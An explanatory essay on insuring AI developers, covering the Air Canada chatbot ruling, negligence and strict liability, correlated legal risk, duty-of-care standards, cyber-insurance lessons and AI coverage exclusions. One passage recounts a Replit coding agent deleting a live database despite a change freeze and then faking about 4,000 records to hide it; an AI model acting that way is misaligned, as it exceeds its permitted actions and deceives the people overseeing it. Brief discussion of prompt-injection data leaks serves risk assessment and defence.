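# Insuring AI developers: standards of care and the safety evidence underwriters can use

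## How liability insurance works and how AI harm reaches it

Liability insurance pays when the law requires the policyholder to compensate someone else. A shop buys it in case a customer slips on a wet floor. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it because their systems may misinform a customer, wreck a database or contribute to an injury, and the victim may sue. Demand for liability insurance depends on the law, because liability rules determine who pays for whose injuries. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a study of US law, makes this point about many industries.

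Underwriting is the insurer's work of deciding, before selling a policy, whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. For most risks, underwriters rely on records of past claims. AI systems change too fast for past claims to be a dependable guide, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report whose lead author works for a company that insures AI. Underwriters have to look instead to the care that the law expects of the company and to tests of the system itself.

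### One claim, from harm to judgment

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims dispute over an airfare decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the legal steps on a small scale.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied in time, but did not get the reduction. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

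Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a branch of negligence that deals with careless false statements, and the tribunal went through the same steps in slightly different words. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was a company serving a consumer. It breached that duty because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline replied that the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but it could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. Causation came through reliance: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. The damage was the difference between the fares, which the tribunal put at C$650.88. With interest and fees Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. (The itemised fares actually come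 to C$670.88. Two slips of C$10 in the tribunal's addition both went against Moffatt.)

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible.

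Gaps in Air Canada's evidence contributed a good deal to this outcome. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not produce them, and it offered no figure of its own for the bereavement fare. It also did not say what kind of chatbot it used. Trout and colleagues list the case as one in which "courts" held the airline liable for a hallucination (a falsehood that an AI model generates and presents as fact). The decision came from a tribunal, which made no finding that the chatbot hallucinated. The record is equally consistent with a scripted program that contained a wrong answer.

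The tribunal is also not a court, as Business Law Today points out, though it still treats the ruling as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Lawyers have disagreed somewhat about the ruling's importance. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents it as a milestone, but also as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many more like it. The ruling is a good illustration of how a claim proceeds, but weak authority for any broader point.

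### Duty, standard and strict liability

A *duty of care* is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Whether it exists depends on the relationship between the two parties. The *standard of care* is how much care that duty demands in a given situation, and a company that falls below it is negligent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and that the standard required the airline to take reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and not misleading.

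The tribunal did not say what would have met that standard. It did not specify how many test questions to use or how often to compare the chatbot's answers with the published policy. Insurers need that detail to predict whether a policyholder would lose a negligence case, though a dispute over C$650 hardly required it.

Under *strict liability* a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Weil and colleagues describe two forms in US law. A company is strictly liable for foreseeable harm from an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that creates a high risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. A commercial seller is strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or accompanying information. The second rule is less strict than it sounds, because a claimant still has to show a defect, and whether a design is defective can depend on whether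 it was reasonable. Weil and colleagues expect this with self-driving cars, where disputes will be less about the driver's care and more about whether the vehicle's design was reasonable.

They also discuss the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. They think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions for a user.

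The value of safety evidence to an insurer depends on whether a claim is for negligence or strict liability. Records of careful testing may defeat a negligence claim outright but cannot defeat a strict liability claim, although the testing may have prevented other accidents and so other claims.

### What the insurer pays

No insurer appears in the Air Canada decision, and a business would normally settle a claim of that size from its own funds. In a larger hypothetical case, with invented figures, the same wrong answer costs 1,000 passengers C$650 each, and the airline reports the loss to its liability insurer. An adjuster, who investigates claims, would first check whether the policy covers this kind of loss and how large the loss is. The insurer would then typically pay for the legal defence and any damages, within the policy's terms.

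Two of those terms determine how much the insurer pays. The *deductible* is what the policyholder pays toward a loss before the insurer pays anything, and the *limit* is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of C$50,000 and a limit of C$500,000, the airline would pay the first C$50,000 of the C$650,000, the insurer the next C$500,000, and the airline the remaining C$100,000. This assumes the policy treats the 1,000 complaints as one loss. If it applied the deductible to each passenger's complaint separately, the insurer would owe nothing, because no complaint would come near C$50,000.

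An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from coverage, as when a homeowner's policy leaves out floods. Insurers often add one through an *endorsement*, an amendment that overrides the general contract. A claim can also fail because of its dates. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, says that under a "claims-made" policy the insurer pays only if both the event and the claim fall within the policy term. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place fifteen months before the ruling, so even a simple dispute can begin and end in different policy years.

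### What the insurer charges

The *premium* is the price of the cover. Its main component is the expected loss, which Klein (2005), in *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry*, defines as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $100,000 claim (invented figures again), the expected loss is $1,000 per firm. Any one firm will lose either nothing or $100,000, but the group will produce about 100 claims a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years. The insurer can therefore charge each firm $1,000, plus something for expenses, profit and the cost of capital, and be fairly sure of meeting the claims.

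This arithmetic depends on losses being independent. If all 10,000 firms rely on one AI model and the model fails, the insurer may face thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers protect themselves against bad years partly by buying *reinsurance*, which is insurance from other insurers. An insurer that sells a $5 million policy might cover the first $1 million of any loss itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the rest.

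The price can also be wrong because the applicant knows more than the insurer. Suppose half of the 10,000 firms are careful, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a claim, and half are careless, with a 1.5 per cent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $1,000. The careful firms have an expected loss of only $500, so they have reason to drop out. If they do, the insurer collects $1,000 each from firms with an expected loss of $1,500. This is called *adverse selection*. If the insurer raises the price, the best of the remaining customers leave in turn, and Klein notes that in the extreme case the pool collapses. AI products are prone to this problem because the difference between careful and careless firms may be invisible from outside. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that both handle financial advice, only one of which has robust output filters and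 human oversight.

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Klein's example is an insured homeowner who leaves faulty wiring unrepaired. A company might likewise stop checking its chatbot's answers once it is insured. Deductibles and limits help by leaving the policyholder with part of the loss, but they also give it less protection. Insurers also offer discounts for safety measures or turn away applicants who show no commitment to safety. Both depend on the insurer being able to verify the precautions.

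### Which policy an AI loss falls under

Liability insurance covers harm to others, while *first-party* insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. One event can produce both kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. For a business that depended on such a database, the cost of rebuilding it would be a first-party loss. If the business sued the company that supplied the agent, the supplier would face a liability claim.

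Most companies already hold several policies, and an AI loss may fall under any of them.

| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage and personal injury to outsiders | A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian |
| Technology errors and omissions | Mistakes in technology products or services | A software vendor's agent corrupts a client's accounts |
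| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and network outages, both the policyholder's own costs and claims by others | An attacker tricks an AI assistant into disclosing customer records |
| Directors and officers | Claims that company leaders mismanaged the business or misled investors | Shareholders sue over a careless statement about what the company's AI can do |

The boundaries between types of cover are unclear. Moffatt's overpaid fare fits poorly under general liability, since he suffered no injury or property damage, and some form of errors and omissions cover seems more likely to apply. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, attribute the confusion to causation, because the same loss can be classified differently depending on which step in the causal chain one focuses on. A false legal citation from a chatbot may count as professional negligence.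 If someone has tampered with the documents an AI system consults, the loss may count as a cyber intrusion or a technology error, and a fake video of an executive ordering a payment may lead to a crime loss.

Much of this cover is *silent*, meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, so an insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from older policies, and others have begun to sell policies that cover it by name.

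### Who in the chain pays

An AI product usually involves several companies. A *foundation model developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a general-purpose model that others can build on. A second company builds a product on that model, as Harvey does for lawyers. The *deployer*, such as a law firm or a bank, then uses the product in its own business.

Customers tend to sue the company they dealt with. Moffatt sued the deployer, and the decision names no supplier of the chatbot. But blame can still pass to a supplier. For example, a shop's AI assistant might promise a refund that the shop does not offer. If the shop uploaded last year's refund policy, the shop is at fault. If the product company's software fetched the wrong document, the product company is at fault. If the model received the right document and misstated it, that points towards the model developer,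 although the product company may have known that the model did this and failed to guard against it.

Weil and colleagues sort cases of AI harm by the kind of failure. If a system is not capable enough for its task, or pursues goals that conflict with its user's, liability will tend to fall on the developers and providers. A user who knew or should have known the system's limits, and deployed it in an unreasonably dangerous way, may also be liable. Someone who deliberately misuses a system is liable but may have too little money to be worth suing, which raises the question of whether the victim can recover from the developer instead. Contracts also affect who pays. Weil and colleagues expect the liability of a firm that writes driving software to depend partly on its agreement with the carmaker, and a shop that has compensated its customer may have a contractual right to recover the money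 from its supplier.

Each of these companies may have a different insurer, so the division of blame also determines which insurer pays. Trout and colleagues write that to divide the blame, an adjuster might have to rerun the customer's question on the model without the product company's software, look for errors in the data used to adapt the model, examine which documents the system retrieved, and read the product company's standing instructions to the model. They add that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in its configuration.

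## Why insurers may need a standard of care

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder is legally required to pay, so it can lose money either because AI systems fail more often than it expected or because judges decide that companies should have done more to prevent the failures. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely adopted standard would make such rulings easier to predict. They disclose that the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), develops and maintains one of the competing standards.

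### How one ruling reaches every policy

Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies that sell AI products, each with a limit of $5 million. Each company has a 1 per cent chance a year of a claim that uses up the whole limit. (These figures are invented.) The insurer should expect two claims a year, costing $10 million in total, or $50,000 per policyholder. If the claims are independent, bad years are fairly mild, with more than five claims in only about one year in 60.

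Then an appeal court rules that reasonable developers repeat their safety tests after every update, which hardly any of the 200 companies do. The products are as safe as they were the day before, but each company's chance of a full claim rises to 10 per cent. The insurer should now expect 20 claims, costing $100 million, in a year for which it budgeted $10 million.

Selling more policies does not help, because an insurer with 400 policyholders collects twice the premium but also owes twice as much after the ruling. Trout and colleagues call legal risk highly correlated because one ruling can turn a speculative legal theory into the minimum care that courts expect of everyone.

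The insurer could try to charge for the ruling in advance. If it gives the ruling a 10 per cent chance in any year, its expected loss is $19 million, or $95,000 per policyholder. The expected loss per policyholder is $72,500 at a 5 per cent chance and $140,000 at 20 per cent. The price therefore nearly doubles across this range, and the probabilities are guesses about what judges will decide. The insurer also needs a reserve, because if it collects $19 million and the ruling comes, it is $81 million short. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return on that reserve, the insurer must charge another $8.1 million a year, or about $40,000 per policyholder.

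An insurer facing these sums may prefer to exclude AI from coverage or keep coverage limits low. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently do both, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars, although they are guarding against shared technical failures as well as legal ones.

### The liability crisis of the 1970s and 1980s

The US market for liability insurance virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from the large literature on the causes that insurers supply liability cover only where the law is stable, or at least changes slowly and predictably. Otherwise they cannot set a price or tell which safety measures will reduce their losses.

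The other lesson concerns harm that takes decades to appear. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the mass lawsuits came much later. Many policies of the period were "occurrence-based", meaning they covered harm that occurred during the policy year, whenever the claim arrived. An insurer could therefore owe money under a policy it had priced a generation earlier, before anyone knew how courts would rule on asbestos claims. A claims-made policy, which covers claims made during the policy year, limits this problem because the insurer can change its price at the next renewal. The insurer would still bear the cost of a ruling that arrived mid-year.

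The crisis only partly supports the argument about correlated rulings. Trout and colleagues say that unforeseen shifts in legal doctrine caused the near-collapse "in part". Slow-arriving claims are a separate cause. Liability insurance also goes through price cycles, in which insurers undercut one another for some years, then raise prices and withdraw cover, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the courts did.

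### What a recognised standard changes

In a negligence case, a US court is supposed to ask whether a further precaution would have been worth its cost. In practice, Trout notes, courts mostly compare the defendant's conduct with its industry's best practices. If an industry has no agreed practices, each side can bring an expert who describes them differently, and verdicts will vary. A *duty-of-care standard* is a written set of requirements meant to show what reasonable care by an AI developer consists of. It gives judges and juries a common starting point.

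If all 200 companies in the earlier example could prove they met such a standard, the adverse ruling might raise their chance of a full claim to 3 per cent instead of 10. The insurer would then expect six claims after the ruling, costing $30 million in total. With a 10 per cent chance of the ruling, the expected loss for each policyholder would fall from $95,000 to $60,000, and the extra cost of the reserve from about $40,000 to $9,000. The whole saving depends on the 3 per cent figure, which is invented. Nobody has measured how much a standard for AI would protect a defendant, and courts have hardly begun to hear the cases that would show it.

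The effect may be modest. Trout and colleagues themselves think that certification will almost never decide a US negligence case on its own. They also observe that in cybersecurity cases, US courts turn to the free framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and rarely mention ISO 27001, the international standard for which many companies seek certification. They expect the same pattern for AI and advise insurers to choose a standard that agrees with NIST's.

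A standard can also create correlated risk. If 200 companies follow the same standard and a court decides that it was too lax, all 200 are exposed to liability at once. This is a strong reason to keep revising the standard, though frequent revision makes it harder for a court to treat any one version as settled practice.

Other benefits do not depend on what courts do. An insurer can turn away any applicant that fails to meet the standard. The standard also reduces adverse selection, since careful companies can use it to show that they are careful. The differences between companies can be large. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models of similar capability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because of differences in safeguards. A certificate would separate companies with safeguards from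 those without, but it would not rank the companies that pass.

Certification also produces records, which Trout and colleagues think may help the defence more than the certificate itself. Air Canada lost partly because it produced so little evidence. A developer with dated test results, a list of known faults and a record of repairs can show a court much more. The same records can defeat the defence if they show that the developer knew of a fault and ignored it.

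### Doing without a standard

Strict liability is the most direct alternative, because nobody has to define carelessness. In the example, it might give each company a steady 4 per cent chance of a full claim. The insurer would expect eight claims a year, costing $40 million, with between three and 13 claims in most years. Cover would cost more than it would in a quiet year under negligence, but the insurer would not have to guess how much care the next court will demand.

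Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, favours this approach for catastrophes, as with nuclear power, and cites workers' compensation as a precedent. US laws of the 1910s made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But that fall began more than a decade after the laws, and better machinery could account for some of it.

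Strict liability leaves some legal uncertainty, because courts would still have to decide what caused the harm, how much to award in damages and, in some product cases, whether the design was reasonable.

A performance guarantee avoids the question of fault in another way. An insurer might promise the buyer of a translation tool a fixed sum for any month in which its error rate exceeds 2 per cent. Someone must measure the error rate, but no court has to decide whether the developer was at fault. Technology companies already make somewhat similar promises. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, recount that Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and that companies including OpenAI and Adobe followed within months. Smaller vendors bought insurance to offer similar assurances. Courts must still decide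 what counts as infringement under these copyright promises. Guarantees also protect only customers, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, who has no contract with its maker, will have to sue.

Insurers can also write their own requirements into the policy without a court's approval. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could demand defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. But a contract between insurer and policyholder does not bind the victim, who can still argue that reasonable care required more. Competition also weakens these requirements, because a company that dislikes one insurer's conditions can go to a less demanding insurer. An industry-wide standard would help with this problem even if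 courts never used it.

Whether an insurer needs a standard therefore depends on what it sells. It can do without one when covering performance guarantees or strict liability, and when selling small policies whose combined losses it could survive after a bad ruling. A standard helps wherever victims must prove negligence. It is nearly necessary when an insurer wants to offer high limits to many similar companies before courts have settled what those companies owe to outsiders. Even then, the insurer could sell less cover or charge for the uncertainty. A few specialty insurers and start-ups are already entering the market for dedicated AI cover with almost no case law.

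### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

So far the standard has only made claims more predictable. Supporters of what scholars call "regulation by insurance" also hope that insurers will make their policyholders safer. The obvious objection is moral hazard, since policyholders may take less care once they are insured.

Trout tries to work out when the benefit outweighs it, starting with the incentives companies have before they buy insurance. (Trout now works at AIUC, which did not fund the research.) Insurance can reduce harm only where companies would otherwise take too little care. If competition, customers and the courts already push a company to take the right amount of care, an insurer has nothing to correct, and cover can only make things worse.

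A company may take too little care because it could never pay for the harm it might cause. For example, if a developer has $20 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm (invented figures), the expected harm is $5 million a year. The developer can lose no more than its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $2.5 million a year but the developer only $100,000, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. If the law made the developer insure the full $500 million, its annual premium would be at least $5 million, and the precaution would cut that by $2.5 million. The developer would then take the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it had done so. The developer would not buy this much insurance voluntarily, so Trout thinks a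 legal requirement may be necessary.

Companies may also neglect safety research because competitors would share the benefits, and they may underestimate disasters they have never experienced. Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers can leave a company that sells a bad product, which gives it a reason to be careful even without insurance.

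The evidence is mixed, roughly as this account predicts. Trout reports studies in which insurance seemed to increase small, frequent pollution or reduce it only slightly, but seemed to reduce harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. In a US study of car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they then became 30 per cent safer still. Simply comparing monitored and unmonitored drivers would have overstated the effect of monitoring, because the drivers who accepted it were already safer.

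Results also depend on the type of insurer. Trout finds the best record among specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders). An ordinary insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement.

Abraham and Schwarcz, whom Trout treats as the leading sceptics, emphasise this last problem. According to Trout, their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* also points to insurers that underprice risk to win business, fail to coordinate, and encourage box-ticking. They do not count deductibles among insurers' methods of preventing harm, because they regard a deductible as an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, and Trout accepts that many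 insurers are not, so the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Trout also cites Baker and Griffith's finding that insurers of company directors often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct.

If courts judge negligence by what a company's industry normally does, an insurer can keep claims down by keeping the normal level of care low. Trout expects an insurer that covers a whole industry to bring careless companies up to the usual standard but to take little interest in research that would raise it. The insurer might even oppose a better standard, since it would expose all its other policyholders to new claims. The argument is theoretical and concerns a monopoly insurer, and Trout lists cases where such an insurer would still welcome higher standards, for example if they made losses less volatile.

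It is nevertheless in some tension with the later report by Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to help write AI standards because insurers pay for the harm. They concede in a footnote that insurers' incentives are only as good as the liability rules. Letting insurers write the standard alone would therefore be unwise under a negligence rule.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, since it also covers a fast-changing technology. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use it to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. In Trout's summary of their work, cyber premiums depend heavily on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and sector, and much less on how good its security is. A company that improves its security may therefore see little change in its premium.

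Trout accepts much of this but thinks that crude prices still do some good. A company that pays more as its operations grow has a reason not to expand a dangerous activity too quickly. But it gets no reward for being careful, because it pays as much as a careless developer of the same size.

Schwarcz and Wolff's more serious complaint is that, after a breach, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. This makes the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to be breached again. A duty-of-care standard might help by requiring a written review of every incident. It might also make the problem worse, because any honest review could show which of the standard's requirements the company had failed to meet, giving lawyers more reason to suppress it. Trout thinks the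 remedy has to come from legislation, through disclosure rules and clearer liability.

Trout's case for cyber insurers rests mainly on their *loss ratios*, meaning claims paid or owed divided by premiums earned. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 the large attacks WannaCry and NotPetya caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the US industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 per cent, lower than in earlier years. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies between 2015 and 2017, only those around the 95th percentile had ratios above 100 per cent. Even the highest ratios rarely went much beyond 130 per cent, and the insurers with those ratios typically recovered within a year or two.

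These figures show that cyber insurance has been profitable, but they are very weak evidence that it prevented attacks. An insurer that pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 60 per cent. If it raises its prices by half and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 40 per cent with no fewer attacks. Adding exclusions or choosing safer customers would also lower the ratio. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to the good results.

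Differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. An insurer with a low loss ratio may be good at protecting its customers, good at choosing low-risk ones, or lucky. A single $10 million claim adds 100 percentage points to the loss ratio of an insurer with $10 million in premiums. To find out whether insurance reduced harm, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without insurance, or track companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement, and count breaches instead of claims.

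Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and premiums then rose too. Trout treats this as a side effect of the COVID-19 pandemic that almost nobody foresaw. Writing a year later, Trout and colleagues instead blame a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, and suggest that insurers could have limited it by requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier. Competition for customers had left underwriters without the leverage to do so. The two explanations are compatible, but only the later one suggests that a shared minimum standard would have saved insurers money, and neither work tests that claim.

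Cyber insurance also covers only a small share of cyber losses. Trout and colleagues report that it pays for 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at an insured company, and for between 1 and 10 per cent of cyber losses across the economy. (They also put total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, which is inconsistent with the 1 to 10 per cent range. Global premiums are about $16 billion, so even if insurers paid out every dollar, a 1 per cent share would imply total losses of $1.6 trillion.) Because insurers bear so little of these losses, their ability to improve security across the economy is limited.

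### The anaesthesia Closed Claims Project

Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. In the 1970s, US anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums. Their professional society and their insurers responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential records of malpractice claims, looks for recurring causes of injury and uses the findings to recommend safer practices. Insurers then gave discounts of 15 to 25 per cent to doctors who adopted those practices.

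Trout and colleagues report improvements, using second-hand figures from medical journals and a patient safety foundation's articles. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent. Premiums also fell substantially, both in dollars and relative to other doctors' premiums, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose.

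The fall in deaths is the most impressive of these figures, but it does not show how much the project contributed, because drugs, equipment and training may also have improved over the two decades. The change in the mix of claims is weaker evidence, because the severe share can fall without any fall in severe claims. With 56 severe claims out of 100, the share would drop to 32 per cent if severe claims fell to about 21 and minor ones stayed at 44, but also if severe claims stayed at 56 and minor ones rose to 119. The comparison with other doctors' premiums is more useful, because improvements across medicine would have helped those doctors too. Trout and colleagues say that the project and similar work by mutual insurers are "widely regarded" as a major driver of the safety gains. This seems plausible, but it is a statement about expert opinion.

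Unlike cyber insurance, the project linked each step to the next. Claims showed which injuries recurred, doctors changed their practice to prevent them, and insurers charged less to those who made the change. A standard for AI developers could work the same way if its requirements were based on real losses and developers who met them paid lower premiums.

Trout and colleagues point out that companies should be more willing to share data about AI than about cybersecurity, because much of the relevant AI data, such as how often a system hallucinates, neither helps attackers nor identifies anyone. But AI data goes out of date within months, while anaesthetists had decades to learn from theirs. US law already lets insurers pool their claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, the main obstacle is that insurers hope to profit from information their competitors lack.

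## Deciding which AI losses to cover

An underwriter considering an AI company first decides which of the company's possible losses to insure. This decision depends partly on the nature of each loss and partly on what the company's other policies cover or exclude.

### Six criteria for an insurable loss

Leung and colleagues judge AI losses by six criteria, condensed from eight that Berliner set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The table gives their scores for four kinds of loss. The column for data leaks through prompt injection uses their scores for the "lethal trifecta", the closest match, because they did not score such leaks separately. Simon Willison uses that term for an AI agent that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages externally.

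| Criterion | False statement to a customer | Data leak through prompt injection | Gradual decline in accuracy | Failure of a shared foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate its likelihood and size | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Policyholders' losses are independent | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a ceiling | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
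| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
| The policyholder neither intends the loss nor grows careless | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |

False statements are good candidates for coverage because they are common enough to measure and the insurer can cap what it pays for them. Leung and colleagues treat the errors as largely independent between deployments, but errors within one deployment are often correlated. An article in the National Law Review points out that a bad email from an employee reaches one customer, while a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands. The underwriter therefore needs to know both how often the system is wrong and how many customers would get the same wrong answer before anyone noticed.

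A data leak through prompt injection depends less on chance, because someone is trying to cause it. Leung and colleagues report that filters catch about 95 per cent of known attack patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed in 100. The risk then depends mostly on how many people want to attack the company, which is hard to estimate.

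The attacker's intent doesn't by itself make the loss uninsurable, since insurers cover burglary. The moral hazard arises because the policyholder chooses whether to give an agent all three of the trifecta's abilities. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, so Leung and colleagues want underwriters to examine how the agent is set up before pricing the risk. Their passing grade for independence seems generous, because a flaw in a widely used product could produce claims from many policyholders at once. EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025, exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot to prompt injection without the user clicking on anything.

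The perfect score for gradual decline, or *model drift*, is also hard to accept. Models lose accuracy as the world comes to differ from their training data, so some decline is expected over a long enough period, like wear on a tyre. Drift becomes insurable if the contract specifies how large a decline, over what period, will trigger payment.

The underwriter should also check who would bear the loss. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a panel at the trade association techUK, where one speaker cited Zillow's house-pricing algorithm. It worked in testing but lost the company $300 million when conditions differed from those in its training data. Zillow bore that loss itself, so a liability policy would not have covered it.

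A shared foundation model fails three of the criteria because one fault could produce claims from every company that uses it. An underwriter can still cover a single company against such a fault, but has to track how many policyholders depend on each model.

### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen offer *affirmative coverage*, meaning the policy expressly covers AI losses. Six are older types of policy, such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently chose one of four codes: affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position. They used language models to help find and check evidence, and settled disagreements by discussion. If doubts remained, they chose the more cautious code.

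No public position was found for 969 pairs. The other 461 were coded as affirmative (243, or 53 per cent), silent (127) or excluded (91).

These figures measure what insurers advertise. If a product page named hallucination, the coders marked it as covered, even though the contract might restrict that cover. Insurers seldom publish their contracts, so the coders had little alternative. They also could not check what insurers had paid, because no affirmative product had a published claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two policy years. Leung and colleagues accept that coding from contracts would produce substantially fewer affirmative results.

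The totals also depend on how literally the coders read each text. They marked AIUC as covering 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re only 12, largely because AIUC describes its cover in broad terms. They counted one exclusion, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, as applying to 39 threats, but the standard generative AI exclusions used across the US market as applying to only three. Leung and colleagues admit that the standard exclusions could reach much further. If these also counted for 39 threats, and the extra 36 pairs previously had no code, the affirmative share would fall from 53 to 49 per cent, so the small majority for affirmative cover is not robust.

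*Coverage Without Casualties?* (2026), a companion study by most of the same researchers, matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Model drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. This suggests that insurers do not design products around the most common incidents, although public records may undercount drift because a company that notices a slow decline in accuracy and fixes it would rarely make the news.

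### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most insured AI risk is still silent, meaning that policies neither expressly cover nor exclude it. The broker Aon puts the share at more than 90 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report.

Under silent coverage, the policyholder can argue for payment, but the insurer can often argue against it. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker may only have emailed an AI assistant that had permission to read the customer records, so the insurer could argue that no access was unauthorized. A separate National Law Review article warns that professional liability insurers may argue that relying on an AI's output is not a "professional service". The law firm Jones Day is more optimistic. Its *"A-Eye" On Coverage*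 (2026) says that self-driving car accidents often fit naturally under general or product liability cover, and that a biased hiring tool may fall under employment practices insurance.

Insurers have faced this kind of ambiguity before, with cyber losses. After the NotPetya attack, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business, pushed property insurers to state explicitly whether their policies covered such losses. US general liability insurers have so far moved mainly towards excluding AI losses.

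Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective in January 2026:

- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

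If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off toxic gas, CG 40 47 would exclude the injury but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot defamed a competitor, both would apply. General liability insurance would probably not have covered Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada anyway, so none of the three exclusions would have made much difference to it. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion could matter more in such a case, because it applies to errors and omissions policies as well as directors' cover. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a company's failure to recognise AI content made by someone else.

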